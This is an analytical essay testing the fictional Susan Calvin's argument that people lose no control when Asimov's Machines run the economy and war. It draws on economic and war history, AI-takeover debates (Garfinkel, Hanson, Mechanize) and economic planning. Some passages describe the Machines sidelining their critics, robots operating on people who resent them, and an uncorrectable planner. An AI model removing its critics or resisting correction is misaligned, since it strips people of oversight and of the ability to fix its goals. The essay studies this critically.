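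Economists came to see the Depression as something people had failed to prevent. In 2002 Ben Bernanke, then a governor of the Federal Reserve, spoke at a ninetieth birthday party for Milton Friedman, who had blamed the Fed for the Depression. "You're right, we did it", Bernanke told him, and he promised that the Fed would not do it again. Six years later he was running the Fed during the 2008 financial crisis. His apology makes sense only if the Fed had the power to influence the economy and either misused it or failed to use it.

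Officials had the lever in 1931, but they disagreed about what it would do, and many believed that a slump had to run its course. They did badly on the third of the five tests, whether people can tell what is happening and why. The control that existed in 2008 came partly from seventy years of debate about that failure and partly from new institutions. The United States began insuring bank deposits in 1934, which removed most people's reason to join a bank run, and only nine insured banks failed that year.

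Still, central bankers did not foresee the 2008 financial crisis, and millions of people lost their homes or jobs. They could limit a collapse once it had started, but the inflation of 2021 to 2023 shows how imprecise even that control was. The central banks of the United States and the euro area both aim for inflation of 2%. Inflation reached 9.1% in America in June 2022 and 10.6% in the euro area that October. The Federal Reserve at first judged that the rise would pass by itself, and it left its main rate near zero until March 2022, although inflation had been above 5% since the summer of 2021. It then raised the rate to more than 5% within a year and a half.

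By mid-2023 American inflation had fallen to about 3%. Economists still dispute how much of the fall the higher interest rates caused, since supply chains were recovering and energy prices were dropping at the same time. Prices did not go back down, so households kept paying more because of the delay. Relief spending in 2020 and 2021 had probably added to the problem, especially in the United States. Hayek warned in 1944 that governments would cause continuous inflation if they tried to keep employment as high as possible by expanding the money supply. The episode partly supports him, because inflation did follow, but it didn't continue, and American unemployment stayed close to 4% while inflation fell.

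People have therefore had a fair amount of control over how deep a slump goes, and slower, less precise control over the general level of prices. They have had very little control over which firms survive or what a particular trade will pay in ten years, and most market economies don't try to control those things. Even over slumps and prices, most people's influence is indirect. Voters choose legislators, who give the central bank its goal and approve the few leaders who set the interest rate. The bank's decisions also affect people far outside its own electorate. A Mexican or Turkish firm that borrowed in dollars pays more when the Federal Reserve raises rates, but has no vote on who runs the Fed.

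### War

The way the First World War began casts doubt on whether people controlled war, even though a war, unlike a drought, starts only when somebody orders it.

A Bosnian Serb shot the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne on 28 June 1914. On 23 July Austria-Hungary gave Serbia a 48-hour ultimatum. Serbia accepted most of it. The German emperor, Wilhelm II, read the reply on 28 July and wrote that it removed every reason for war, but Austria-Hungary declared war that day. On 29 July the Russian tsar, Nicholas II, called off the general mobilisation of his army. His generals told him that a partial mobilisation would ruin their plans, and the next day he gave in and reinstated the order. On 1 August Wilhelm, who briefly believed that Britain might keep France out of the war, asked his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to send the whole army east. Moltke replied that he could not improvise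 the deployment of a million men. By 4 August five great powers were at war, and about nine million soldiers would die.

Two emperors had tried to change the course of events and found that they could take almost no partial measures. Military planners had built the armies around railway timetables, and each government feared that pausing would let its enemy get ahead. Historians still disagree about how far this excuses anyone. Fritz Fischer argued in the 1960s that Germany's leaders wanted a war, or at least knowingly risked one. Christopher Clark, in a 2012 book, described leaders in several capitals who stumbled into it like sleepwalkers. If Fischer is right, a small group of people had more control over the outbreak than Clark's account allows, and used it badly, but the soldiers had none in either account.

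In October 1962 the machinery was faster and far more destructive, and people stopped it. John F. Kennedy learned on 16 October that the Soviet Union was putting nuclear missiles in Cuba. He had six days to deliberate in secret. Many of his advisers wanted an air strike at first, but he chose a naval blockade, which gave the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, time to turn his ships round. On 28 October Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles. In return the United States publicly promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to take its own missiles out of Turkey. Kennedy had recently read Barbara Tuchman's history of August 1914, and told his brother that he did not want anyone to write a similar book about October.

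Kennedy and Khrushchev were also lucky. On 27 October a Soviet crew shot down an American spy plane over Cuba without Moscow's permission. The same day American destroyers dropped small charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts its captain wanted to fire, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war at between one in three and even. The two leaders could choose their goal and change course, but their information was poor and messages between them took hours. In 1963 their governments set up a direct line.

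### Has war declined?

Two crises can't show whether people have gained control over war in general, so researchers have also looked at statistics. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that war has declined over the long run, and especially since 1945. In *The Decline of War and Conceptions of Human Nature*, Pinker writes that many people doubt this decline because they think it requires a romantic view of human nature, and he replies that it is compatible with a hard-headed one.

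The best-known statistical challenge goes back to Richardson, the weather forecaster, who also counted wars. He proposed that new wars begin at random, at a steady average rate, and that their sizes follow a power law, in which most wars are small and a few are enormous. Clauset tested this on 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. Above about 7,000 deaths, he estimates that the probability of a war of size *x* is proportional to *x* to the power −1.53. The chance of a war exceeding a given size is then proportional to that size to the power −0.53, so each tenfold increase in size multiplies the chance by about 0.3. Of the wars that pass 10,000 deaths, roughly three in ten also pass 100,000, and about three in ten of those pass a million.

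When war sizes are this uneven, long quiet periods turn up by chance. Clauset counted a war as large if at least 26,625 people died in battle. Ten such wars began between 1914 and 1939, and only five between 1940 and 2003. To see whether five was surprisingly few, he kept the starting years of all 95 wars, gave each war a size drawn at random from the historical sizes, and repeated this many times. Of the simulated histories, 62% contained a stretch at least as long and at least as peaceful. The post-war pattern would have to continue for about another hundred years after 2003 to be statistically significant.

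Clauset says that his test can rule out a dramatic change after 1945 but not a smaller one, so it doesn't show that nothing changed. The test needs a century and a half of relative peace to detect an improvement, so it would miss a real one for most of that time.

The political scientist Bear Braumoeller went further in *Only the Dead* (2019). According to the Mershon Center's *What's preventing the next world war?* (2019), he found no long-term decline in the frequency or deadliness of war over 200 years, apart from a drop at the end of the Cold War in how often conflicts began. He estimated that if people keep fighting 50 wars a century, there is about a 13% chance that one of them will kill more than 1% of the world's population in battle during the next hundred years.

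Much of the dispute is about what to count. Pinker told National Geographic that an earlier study by Braumoeller lumped together minor clashes and wars that kill large numbers of people. Firing cruise missiles into Sudan, as the United States did in 1998, carried far less risk of escalation than invading Iraq. Clauset objects to dividing deaths by world population, which has grown so much in 200 years that almost any series divided by it will seem to fall. He also sees little evidence that wars grow in proportion to population. But Nils Petter Gleditsch (2015) argues in *More on the Waning of War* that battle deaths have also declined in absolute numbers since the Second World War.

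Newer statistical work has not settled whether war has declined. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) found no evidence of a decline in the risk of death in battle between 1816 and 2007 when it used the raw sizes of wars. *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026), however, reports an identifiable break in the series of battle deaths. *Pi-Change* (2026) also finds support for a less lethal period after the world wars, but its method assumed at the outset that 1914 and 1939 were likely turning points. A review of the debate, *Is war in decline* (2025), concludes that wars between great powers have declined since 1945, but that war in general has not necessarily done so.

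The Uppsala Conflict Data Program recorded 65 conflicts involving at least one state in 2025, the most since its figures begin in 1946 (Uppsala University, *UCDP*, 2026). Eight were between states, also a record, up from two in 2023. Organised violence killed about 244,600 people, and the war between Russia and Ukraine accounted for some 62% of battle deaths. *Conflict trends* (Siri Aas Rustad, 2026) gives a total of more than 255,000 from the same program's data. The conflict counts include conflicts with as few as 25 battle deaths in a year, so they can't simply extend Clauset's series. Thirteen of the 65 conflicts reached 1,000 battle deaths in the year, the most since 1992.

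The trend in deaths is limited evidence about control, because deaths might fall through luck alone or hold steady because leaders kept choosing to fight. Braumoeller's account of how wars grow bears on control more directly. He thinks people do control the start and end of wars, but leaders hate to lose, so they make a series of decisions that each seem reasonable and perhaps reversible. The series can end in a catastrophe that none of them intended. He also thinks people care about peace but rank other things above it. To the extent that he is right, some wars continue because leaders use their control to pursue goals other than peace, and others because no single leader controls the combined result of everyone's decisions.

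He also found that international orders, such as the Western one after 1945, have mostly kept the peace among their members while making war with rival orders more likely. This suggests that institutions can give people some control over war, as deposit insurance did over bank runs, but only within the group that shares them.

### The three cases on the five tests

The table applies the five tests to each case. It scores storms separately from the deaths they cause, because people can do much more to reduce the deaths than to control the storms. The scores are for recent decades. Calvin's claim would have been closer to true in 1850, when there were hardly any storm warnings and few central banks would deliberately fight a slump.

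| Test | Storms and droughts | Deaths from them | Slumps and inflation | War |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can people choose the goal? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, each side separately |
| Does the outcome follow their choice? | Hardly | Largely | Partly | Partly |
| Can they tell what is happening and why? | Yes, for up to about two weeks ahead | Mostly | Partly, and often late | Poorly in a crisis |
| Can they correct it in time? | No | Usually, where warnings and shelters exist | Often for slumps, slowly for inflation | Sometimes, as in 1962 but not 1914 |
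| Whose choice counts? | Nobody's | Governments', with pressure from voters in democracies | Central bankers' and legislators' | A few leaders' |
| **The claim of no prior control** | **True** | **False** | **Half true** | **Half true** |

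## If people never had control, is there nothing to lose?

Calvin's history is right about storms and at best half right about slumps and wars, but she might still have a good argument. Someone who never had much say over the price of bread could reasonably ask what she would lose by leaving it to a competent machine. Written out in steps, Calvin's reasoning goes like this:

1. People never controlled the climate, the economy or war.
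2. Nobody can lose what they never had.
3. So people lose no control when the Machines take these things over.
4. The forces that used to settle people's fate were blind, whereas the Machines understand those forces and manage them for people's good.
5. So people gain security and give up nothing for it.

The argument is strongest for someone like a farmer in the invented town, where the kind machine spares 190 households from hunger. Her food used to depend on the weather. She had no control over the price before and has none now, but she gains control over her own life, because a family that can count on eating can save money or send a child to school. Calvin could say something similar to an American who lost her savings in the bank failures of 1931. Officials could have rescued the bank, but she had no real say in whether they did.

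Step 1 is partly false, so step 3 holds only for things people didn't control. Step 2 is true, but it covers only control, and people might lose something else, such as the chance of gaining control later. Step 4 rests on Calvin's guess about what the Machines are doing, which nobody in the story can check. Step 5 also assumes that control was the only thing people stood to lose.

### Partial control

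When the town replaces its taxed market with the kind machine, its control score falls from 40 to 0. A real country could lose control in the same way. If a program set American interest rates to meet a target that no legislature could change, voters would lose even the indirect influence they have now.

Calvin could reply that such control was hardly worth having, since the Federal Reserve made the Depression worse. That may be a good reason to give it up, but he would still be conceding that people lose something. He would also be judging people's control by one of its worst moments. People handled the 2008 crisis better, and they would have lost the chance to do so if machines had taken over for good in 1931.

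### A new controller

A manager with a target can undo what people do, even without meaning them any harm. A storm has no aims and does not adapt to defences, so when Bangladesh built embankments and shelters, later cyclones did not change in response.

Suppose the town adds a €6 levy to the weekly basket and gives the money to its farmers to help them. The kind machine detects that the price has risen to €56, pays the farmers €6 less for their crops, and brings the price back to its usual €50. The farmers are no better off. A thermostat compensates for an open window in the same way. The better the machine is at holding its target, the less anyone else can move the price.

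If Calvin is right, Asimov's Machines go further and remove their critics from positions of influence. This does more lasting damage than cancelling a levy, because it weakens the people who might demand a different target. Nobody controlled world steel output before the Machines did, but now people would have to displace them before taking control themselves. Calvin overlooks this in her third step because she compares only how much control people have before and after.

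The best reply is that markets can also thwart government policy. On 16 September 1992 the British government raised its interest rate from 10% to 12% and announced a further rise to 15%, to keep the pound within an agreed range against other European currencies. Speculators kept selling, and Britain gave up that evening. But the speculators wanted to make money on the pound and had no interest in stopping Britain from ever managing its economy. A month later the government replaced its exchange-rate target with an inflation target.

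A machine that manages the economy can also receive complaints, which a storm can't. This is an advantage if the complaints can change the machine's target. Otherwise, people are still under a controller they can't correct.

### The chance of control later

Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, largely agrees with Calvin about the long run. In *A thought on how we describe existential risks from misaligned AI*, he points out that nobody decided that farming should replace hunting and gathering, or that slavery should become common. As long as societies compete strongly or drift at random, he writes, "no generation ever really gets to choose the future". He therefore finds it unclear what people mean when they worry about "losing control of our future".

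He suggests some clearer versions of the worry, including that humanity may have a rare opportunity to take control of its future and might miss it. A commenter on his post adds that people can lose the potential for control even if they never had control. This objection works even if Calvin's history is entirely correct.

How good that opportunity is depends partly on whether people can restrain competition. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi argues that farming spread because farmers got more food from the same land than foragers did, so their groups grew larger and tended to win fights over territory. Early farmers were also more malnourished and diseased than foragers, and most people would probably not have chosen the change. But Stone Age people could not coordinate across the world, so their failure to choose is weak evidence of what people with better means of coordinating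 could do.

Assadi describes three conditions that could let people avoid a future driven by competition. A world government could ban practices that are advantageous but unwanted. States could coordinate closely enough to do the same. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that each community could ignore its rivals. If at least one of these is necessary, a simple multiplication gives a minimum chance that humanity won't choose its future. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a world government has a 30% chance, strong coordination a 30% chance if there is no world government, and strong defence a 20% chance if there is neither. The chance of having none of them is

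0.7 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 0.39

so people would have at most a 61% chance of choosing their future. It could be much lower, because they would also need to know what their choices would lead to. But even a 10% chance would be something to lose, and Calvin says the Machines have ended conflict "for all time".

People might not use the opportunity well. Garfinkel notes that missing it is bad only if they would have chosen a better future than the one they would have got anyway. Assadi warns that trying to stop competition from shaping people's values could be hopeless or create serious risks of its own.

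People might also gain control through machines. Assadi suggests that AI systems able to do almost all human work could keep a society's values stable for as long as the systems ran. He would count this as humanity choosing its future if some group of people had decided on the systems' goals. By that standard, humanity might have chosen its future even under Asimov's Machines, since human engineers gave them the rule against letting people come to harm. But later generations would have had no say in that choice and could not change it.

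### Ties to human needs

A baker sells bread because people are hungry and can pay. If she bakes something nobody wants, she soon goes out of business, even if no official notices her mistake. Governments at war depend on people too. Russia left the First World War after a revolution in which its soldiers refused orders. Markets and armies can do terrible things, but they stop working if enough people stop taking part. A machine's plan might not need people's cooperation, and it serves their needs only if somebody designs it to.

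The New Atlantis' *The Problem with ‘Friendly’ Artificial Intelligence* makes a deeper version of this objection. It quotes the philosopher Hans Jonas, who held that only living things have needs and act on them, and argues that a machine with no longings of its own could not comprehend human ones. In its example, a child asks a robot babysitter for ice cream, and the robot has to weigh the child's health against his pleasure, and perhaps against his sadness that day. This inability to comprehend longings seems to matter less for basic goods than for everything else. A machine planner can count hungry households without feeling hunger, but it might neglect things people care about that nobody thought to measure.

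Markets are also less closely tied to human needs than they seem, because sellers respond to money, and in 1943 the labourers of Bengal had too little money to buy enough food. A program built to leave as few people hungry as possible would have served them far better. This is a strong argument for a well-designed plan, but it doesn't help much if the designers choose the wrong target. People fed by a single planner may then have nowhere else to go, whereas the customers of a bad baker can shop elsewhere and put him out of business.

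### A competent despot

Calvin's argument applies equally to a general who rules in place of the Machines. If he understands economics, means well, and fewer people go hungry under him, then by her reasoning his subjects have lost nothing, because they never controlled the weather or the price of grain anyway.

Defenders of empire made a similar argument. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill, who had spent his career at the East India Company, called despotism a legitimate way to govern "barbarians", provided the aim was to improve them. Even he expected it to end once people could improve through free and equal discussion, whereas Calvin sets no such limit on the Machines.

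Calvin could answer that a machine lacks a despot's vices, since it doesn't want luxury and won't hand power to an unfit heir. But on her own theory, the Machines sideline their critics to protect themselves, as despots do when they fear rivals.

A ruler's good intentions also don't determine how much freedom people keep. *Perfect Servants* (Stoddard, 2006) compares Asimov's robots with those in Jack Williamson's 1947 story "With Folded Hands". Williamson's robots exist "To Serve and Obey, and Guard Men from Harm", which is close to the rules Asimov's robots follow. They won't let people cook, because kitchens contain knives, or read novels, because the characters are unhappy. If someone resents this protection, the robots operate on his brain. Stoddard reads both writers' robots as symbols of the planned economy. Asimov's resemble government agencies as their supporters saw them, and Williamson's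 resemble those agencies as seen by people who feared them.

Calvin could also accept the comparison and say that if a despot were kind and competent, and certain to stay that way, his subjects might have no complaint. This reply is consistent, but it assumes that only people's welfare matters, which her argument never establishes.

### Did earlier generations choose the future?

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that people could ever have kept the future in line with their wishes. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* (2023), he assumes that human culture is very flexible and has changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy. He expects that pace to rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. People may therefore live alongside more powerful descendants who don't share their values, even if those descendants are human. "Our default future was never going to be aligned",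 he writes, meaning that it was never going to match what people today want.

In an earlier comment, reproduced in *2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion”*, Hanson says that parents have always tried to pass on their values, "with modest success". He calls people who would use central control to stop values from changing "value totalitarians", and he is wary of the concentration of power this would require. In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), he argues that AI systems are "literally our descendants", so fighting them because they seem strange would be an evolutionary mistake.

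The comparison with descendants is the weakest part of the argument. The forum post that reproduces his comment replies that one could call a computer virus our child too. It adds that someone needs to show why AI systems resemble children in the ways that matter. A commenter there says that new generations have not typically had both the ability and the desire to exterminate their ancestors. Garfinkel thinks human biology at least strongly biases people towards certain values, and an AI system need not share that bias.

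Hanson also gives evidence that people can refuse change. He says that some fifty years ago the public got an unusually vivid view of a nuclear-powered future and "basically voted no". He fears that the world may do the same with AI and each big change after it, until progress stops. He would not fear this unless he thought the public could stop a technology. His main objection is to how people would use their control. Joe Carlsmith examines Hanson's critique in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?* and agrees that people should take seriously civilisation's accumulated wariness of those who seek this kind of control.

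Hanson doesn't reject collective control altogether. *Culture-Guiding Futarchy* sets out his favourite remedy for harmful cultural drift. He says it is unusual among remedies because it would give humanity some conscious control. Under futarchy, voters choose how to measure success, and betting markets are used to judge which policies would achieve it. He would base perhaps 30% of that measure on a distant goal that people hold sacred, such as the date when a million people live in space.

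### Can people refuse a technology?

Calvin says people never controlled the economy. The founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, go further and say people have little choice about handing it over to machines. Their paper *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) compares humanity to a stream running into a valley, where barriers can only delay its arrival at the bottom.

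Barnett and colleagues argue that technologies appear soon after they become possible, whatever people want. Part of their evidence is simultaneous discovery. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium. Isolated societies also arrived at similar inventions. When the Spanish reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs already had irrigation, currency and a tax bureaucracy.

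They deal with two apparent counterexamples. Countries could restrict nuclear power because coal, oil and gas did nearly the same job. They concede that human cloning is an exception, but say it would take decades or longer to give anyone a competitive advantage. They think nuclear weapons are a better test, because nothing else could replace them and many countries built them despite efforts to stop their spread. They expect full automation to be just as hard to resist, because a person with a vacuum cleaner can clean only one room at a time, while a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody present.

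Drago objects in *Technocalvinism* that this argument shifts from all technologies to only those that give a decisive advantage. If any technology that people refuse is then counted as not decisive, no example could disprove the claim. He also points out that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but did not use them for transport.

His best example is renewable energy. Solar power was too expensive to compete with coal, but governments paid for it anyway because they wanted cleaner electricity. A German law passed in 2000 guaranteed owners of new solar panels about 51 euro cents per kilowatt-hour for twenty years, far above the market price. Factories expanded to meet the demand, first in Germany and then on a much larger scale in China, and panels became cheaper as output grew. Worldwide, the cost of electricity from new large solar plants fell by about 90% between 2010 and 2023. Drago overstates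 renewables' share of electricity when he says they now supply close to half. They supplied about a third in 2024, although they made up nearly half of generating capacity.

Mechanize could reply that solar power would have become cheap eventually. That may be true, but the delay would have meant decades more coal smoke. The case shows that governments can change which of several competing technologies wins, and how soon, but not that they could give up a technology with no good substitute. Drago hopes AI tools that assist workers will compete with systems that replace them, but he admits this would be difficult and the opportunity may pass.

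Nuclear weapons don't support the image of the stream as well as Mechanize suggests. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Nine had them in 2025, South Africa had dismantled its own, and nobody had used one in war since 1945. People could not undo the invention, but treaties, alliances and threats probably greatly influenced how many countries built the bomb and what they did with it.

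Assadi gives a reason not to rely too heavily on such examples. Many countries today can keep rules that put them at a competitive disadvantage, partly because people are far richer than they need to be to survive and technology changes too fast for competition to eliminate every inefficient practice. If growth eventually stops, both of these conditions may end.

Barnett and colleagues make a plausible case that people would struggle to give up a technology with large and immediate advantages, but they don't show that people's choices make no difference. They allow that delay and regulation may be possible, and a society that delays a change for thirty years has controlled how its members live for a good part of their lives. Even if every country ends up with machines running its economy, people might still be able to decide whether voters can change the machines' targets. And if people can't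 prevent the change at all, it can still be a loss, as death is even though it is inevitable.

### Whether losing control is bad

Calvin's argument conflates whether people lose control with whether they are worse off for it. Garfinkel separates the question of whether the outcome will be worse from the question of whether people will have less freedom to choose it. He thinks the outcome of the AI revolution could be much worse by today's values than farming was by the values of hunter-gatherers, but that wouldn't show that people have less freedom to choose than their ancestors had. Bales notes that a cruel dictator losing control over a society differs from a democracy losing it.

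Mechanize answers the second question mostly with hope. Barnett and colleagues expect full automation to bring abundance and cures that greatly extend people's lives. The essay *Water Above the Ocean* largely agrees with them that technology shapes society, but objects that they spend only "a paragraph and a half" on why automation would be good, after arguing at length that it is inevitable.

Someone who cares only about welfare should reject Calvin's claim that people have nothing to lose, but might still accept the Machines. For her, control is useful mainly as insurance against mistakes, and that insurance can be worth a lot. In the invented town, the taxed market leaves 70 households short of food each year and the kind machine leaves 10. Suppose the machine has a 1% chance each year of going wrong, after which it leaves 500 households short every year until somebody corrects it. If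 nobody can, the chance that it has gone wrong by year *t* is 1 − 0.99<sup>*t*</sup>, which reaches 39% by year 50. Over those fifty years, it leaves an average of about 117 households short each year, compared with the market's 70. If the town can correct the machine after one bad year, the average is about 15.

She should therefore want a machine that the town can correct, even if she doesn't care who decides things. She could accept one that nobody can correct only if it were extraordinarily reliable. In this example, its chance of going wrong each year would have to be about one in 200 or less for it to beat the market over fifty years. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz similarly says of advanced AI, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, that people could accept a future they don't control and try to make it a good one, but he thinks this would be very hard, especially if they lost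 control by accident.

Whether control matters for its own sake is harder to settle. Two towns could get exactly the same food at the same prices forever, while one votes on its food policy and a machine sets the other's. Someone who cares only about welfare has to call them equally good unless people enjoy having a say. There is some evidence that they do. In 2000 the economists Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer reported that people in Swiss cantons with more direct democracy were happier, and that foreigners, who couldn't vote, benefited less. A later Swiss study found no robust link once it allowed for differences in language and culture.

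Someone who values self-government would prefer the voting town whatever the surveys found. She might compare the other town to a grown man whose parents choose his job and his wife. Even if they choose well and he is content, he isn't living his own life. A sceptic can answer that one voter among millions hardly runs her own life either. The comparison works better for a town of 1,000 households than for a country, although a citizen of a large country can still argue, organise and help to remove a government.

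With storms, the Machines take nothing away from someone who values self-government, though she may still object to living under a master that people can't remove. With slumps, prices and war, they do take something valuable from her, even if they never make a mistake. She has no reason to oppose machines in general, because the obedient machine gives the town more control than its market did. But if the only choice is between the taxed market and the kind machine, keeping the vote means 60 more households go short of food, and she has to be willing to defend that to those households.

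## Could machines pursue goals that people choose, and whose goals would they be?

Many socialists have hoped that a whole country could have a machine like the invented town's, which does what it is told. Economists began arguing about whether such planning could work long before there were computers.

In 1920 the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises claimed that a socialist state could not plan rationally. If the state owns every factory and machine, nobody trades them, so they have no market price. Without prices, planners can't tell whether a ton of steel would do more good in an oven or a railway. Oskar Lange, a Polish socialist, replied in 1936 that a planning board could set the prices itself. It would raise the price of steel when factories wanted more than there was and lower it when steel piled up, until supply matched demand. Friedrich Hayek and others doubted that any board could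 do this for hundreds of thousands of goods.

By the 1960s Lange thought computers had settled his dispute with Hayek. In *The Computer and the Market*, published in 1967, two years after his death, he imagines answering Hayek again and writes, "so what's the trouble?" Planners could put all the supply and demand equations on a computer, he argues, and have the prices in less than a second. He thought the market looked old-fashioned because it has to find the same prices by trial and error.

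Lange still expected to need markets for problems too large for any computer. But he thought planners with computers could compare paths of growth over decades, which markets do badly. A country could then decide how much to consume now and how much to invest for future generations. In a market, that balance results from millions of separate decisions to save and borrow.

### Chile's attempt

Salvador Allende's socialist government in Chile took over much of the country's industry, and in 1971 it invited Stafford Beer, a British management consultant, to help run it. *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning* (Samothrakis, 2020) describes the result, Project Cybersyn, as the closest anyone has come to putting an automated planning system into even partial operation.

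Factories sent figures on output, raw materials and absent workers to Santiago by telex, a network of connected typewriters. A program on a mainframe computer compared the figures with each factory's usual pattern. If something looked wrong, the factory's managers heard first, and officials higher up heard only if the problem continued. On the five tests, Cybersyn helped people to tell what was happening and to correct it in time, but it did not work out what the country should produce.

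The project's best-known success depended on the telex machines more than the software. In October 1972 truck owners went on strike against the government. Officials used the telex network to find out where food and fuel were short and to direct the trucks that were still running. Beer's team also built a control room, but the government never ran the economy from it. Beer designed a dial that citizens could turn to show how satisfied they were, but Chile never adopted it.

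The army overthrew Allende in September 1973, and the new regime scrapped Cybersyn, so nobody knows whether it would have given workers more control over their factories or the national government more control over workers.

### Knowledge that planners don't have

Lange assumed that planners would know which equations to solve. Hayek had questioned this in his 1945 essay "The Use of Knowledge in Society". He argued that much of the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among people who each know something about their own time and place, such as which ships are about to leave half empty. Much of it is out of date before anyone can report it.

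Markets cope through prices, as in Farrell's example of the battery maker. In Hayek's own example, a tin mine closes, the price rises, and people all over the world use less tin or switch to something else, though hardly any of them know why.

Some of the knowledge doesn't exist until people trade, a point Hayek developed in a 1968 lecture on competition. James Hanley, in an essay for AIER, an American free-market institute, applies it to Asimov's Machines. Someone who buys a bottle of water for $2 on a hot day shows it is worth at least $2 to her. She may not know how much more she would have paid, or what a second bottle would be worth, until she has to decide. Businesses guess from past sales and keep updating their guesses. Hanley thinks the Machines could copy this only once, because after that they would direct every exchange, leaving no free trade to produce new data.

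Hanley concludes this too quickly. A planner could sell water at $2 in one town and $3 in another, and compare how many bottles sold. Even Lange's original scheme left shoppers free to spend their wages as they liked. Cosma Shalizi's *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012) notes that unsold stock can give producers the same sort of feedback as prices. Hanley's objection is stronger for things that nobody makes yet. In a market, someone with a strange idea for a new oven can borrow money, build it and go bankrupt if she is wrong. A planner would have to fund many ideas that look foolish on existing data, and then admit which ones had failed.

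Existing data can be bad too. *Optimizing things in the USSR* (Said, 2016) cites a researcher on Soviet planning who complained that he spent 90% of his time cleaning data and 10% modelling. Factory managers also had good reason to lie, since a manager who admitted that his plant could produce more would get a higher target. Shalizi sees no good mathematical remedy for this.

Hanley doesn't think good data would be enough to make the Machines work, because politicians would tinker with them. Suppose Congress created a Department of Economic Planning. Its programmers would have to decide how much a human life is worth, and whether an old person's counts for as much as a child's. Members of Congress would add their own demands. For example, American manufacturers like cheap imported steel, so a program that maximized efficiency would not put a tariff on it. But the steel companies would complain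 to the politicians they fund, who would trade votes with colleagues until the program favoured American steel. He expects the same under a dictator, who would also have an ideology and favourites.

Only a planner beyond human control would be safe from tinkering, and Hanley points out that such a planner might have interests that conflict with people's. He leaves it to others to judge how likely that is.

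Hanley's standard is efficiency, so he counts political tinkering as a fault. But tinkering also lets people correct a planner's goal, which matters to someone who cares about control. A program that no politician can change would be another example of the kind machine. Everyone else would lose control if the steel companies succeeded, but not if a change followed a fair vote, even if it made the economy less efficient.

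### How much arithmetic does a plan take?

C4SS, an anarchist think tank, notes that people often confuse two separate problems, collecting the data and calculating the plan. The calculation became much easier to study after 1939, when the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich developed what is now called linear programming while helping the plywood industry. A linear program finds how much of each product to make so that a weighted total of the products is as large as possible without exceeding the available resources. "Linear" means, for example, that twice as much bread takes exactly twice as much flour.

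Suppose a bakery has 100 sacks of flour and 80 hours of oven time a week. A batch of bread takes two sacks and one hour. A batch of cake takes one sack and two hours. If the bakery makes *b* batches of bread and *c* of cake, its limits are

2*b* + *c* ≤ 100 (flour)

*b* + 2*c* ≤ 80 (oven time)

The planner has to find the plan that scores the most points within these limits, so somebody has to decide how many points a batch of each product is worth. The best plan is always at a corner of the range the limits allow, and there are three corners besides making nothing.

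| Points per batch | 50 bread, no cake | 40 bread, 20 cake | No bread, 40 cake | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bread 3, cake 2 | 150 | **160** | 80 | Some of each |
| Bread 3, cake 1 | **150** | 140 | 40 | Only bread |
| Bread 1, cake 3 | 50 | 100 | **120** | Only cake |

The flour and the ovens are the same in every row. The town eats bread, cake or both depending on the points.

A person can solve this problem with a pencil, but the work grows much faster than the number of products. For *n* products, *m* limits and a permitted error of *ε*, Shalizi gives the best guarantee he knew of for the number of steps. It is proportional to

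(*m* + *n*)<sup>3/2</sup> × *n*<sup>2</sup> × log(1/*ε*)

If the number of limits grows in step with the number of products, the time grows roughly as *n*<sup>3.5</sup>. Twice as many products take about 11 times as long, and a thousand times as many take about 30 billion times as long. Accepting a rougher plan saves relatively little time, because the error affects the time only through its logarithm. Allowing an error of 1% instead of 0.01% only halves the time.

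The economist Alec Nove reported that the Soviet Union had 12 million different products in 1983, down to particular types of ball bearing. Shalizi says good software on a 2012 desktop computer could solve a planning problem of that size in a few minutes, which he generously rounds down to one second. But a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so the planner has to treat the same coat in different places as different products. With only a thousand places, there would be 12 billion products, and solving the problem would take about a thousand years instead of one second.

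He considers some ways around this. Planners could calculate only the prices and let firms trade at them, but as far as anyone knew, that was just as hard as calculating the whole plan. They could also split the economy into many small problems and ignore most of the links between them. But then each small problem would be much like a firm, and ignoring the links would cause mistakes much like the disorder of a market.

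Shalizi joked that the optimal planned economy might become feasible in the early 22nd century. By 2026 that looked too pessimistic. The fastest supercomputer at the end of 2025 was about 110 times as fast as the fastest in June 2012, and a speedup that large would cut his thousand years of computing to about nine. Better methods can help even more than faster computers. The mathematician Martin Grötschel estimated that a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003, and most of the gain came from better methods.

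Shalizi's formula also describes the worst case for one family of methods. Newer solvers avoid the step in those methods that takes the most computation, and some run on the same kind of chips as AI models. In 2025 David Applegate and colleagues at Google tested one of these solvers on eleven very large problems. The largest had 6.3 billion entries, each linking a variable to a limit, such as the amount of bread to the supply of flour. The solver came within 1% of the best answer on eight of the eleven, in under six days each on a single machine. A plan for 12 billion products might have 100 billion entries, about 16 times as many as the largest of these problems. Such a plan is still too large for that machine, but solving it is no longer a century away.

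Samothrakis claims that it would be trivial to plan for 50,000 industrial goods and 5,000 final goods on ordinary hardware. That is about one two-hundredth of the number of goods on the Soviet list. He proposes recalculating the plan every night and using it only for necessities such as food, shelter and electricity, with the rest left to markets. He accepts that Hayek's objection is still very valid where people's tastes differ widely and keep changing, but thinks it has little force for necessities, since most people want much the same ones.

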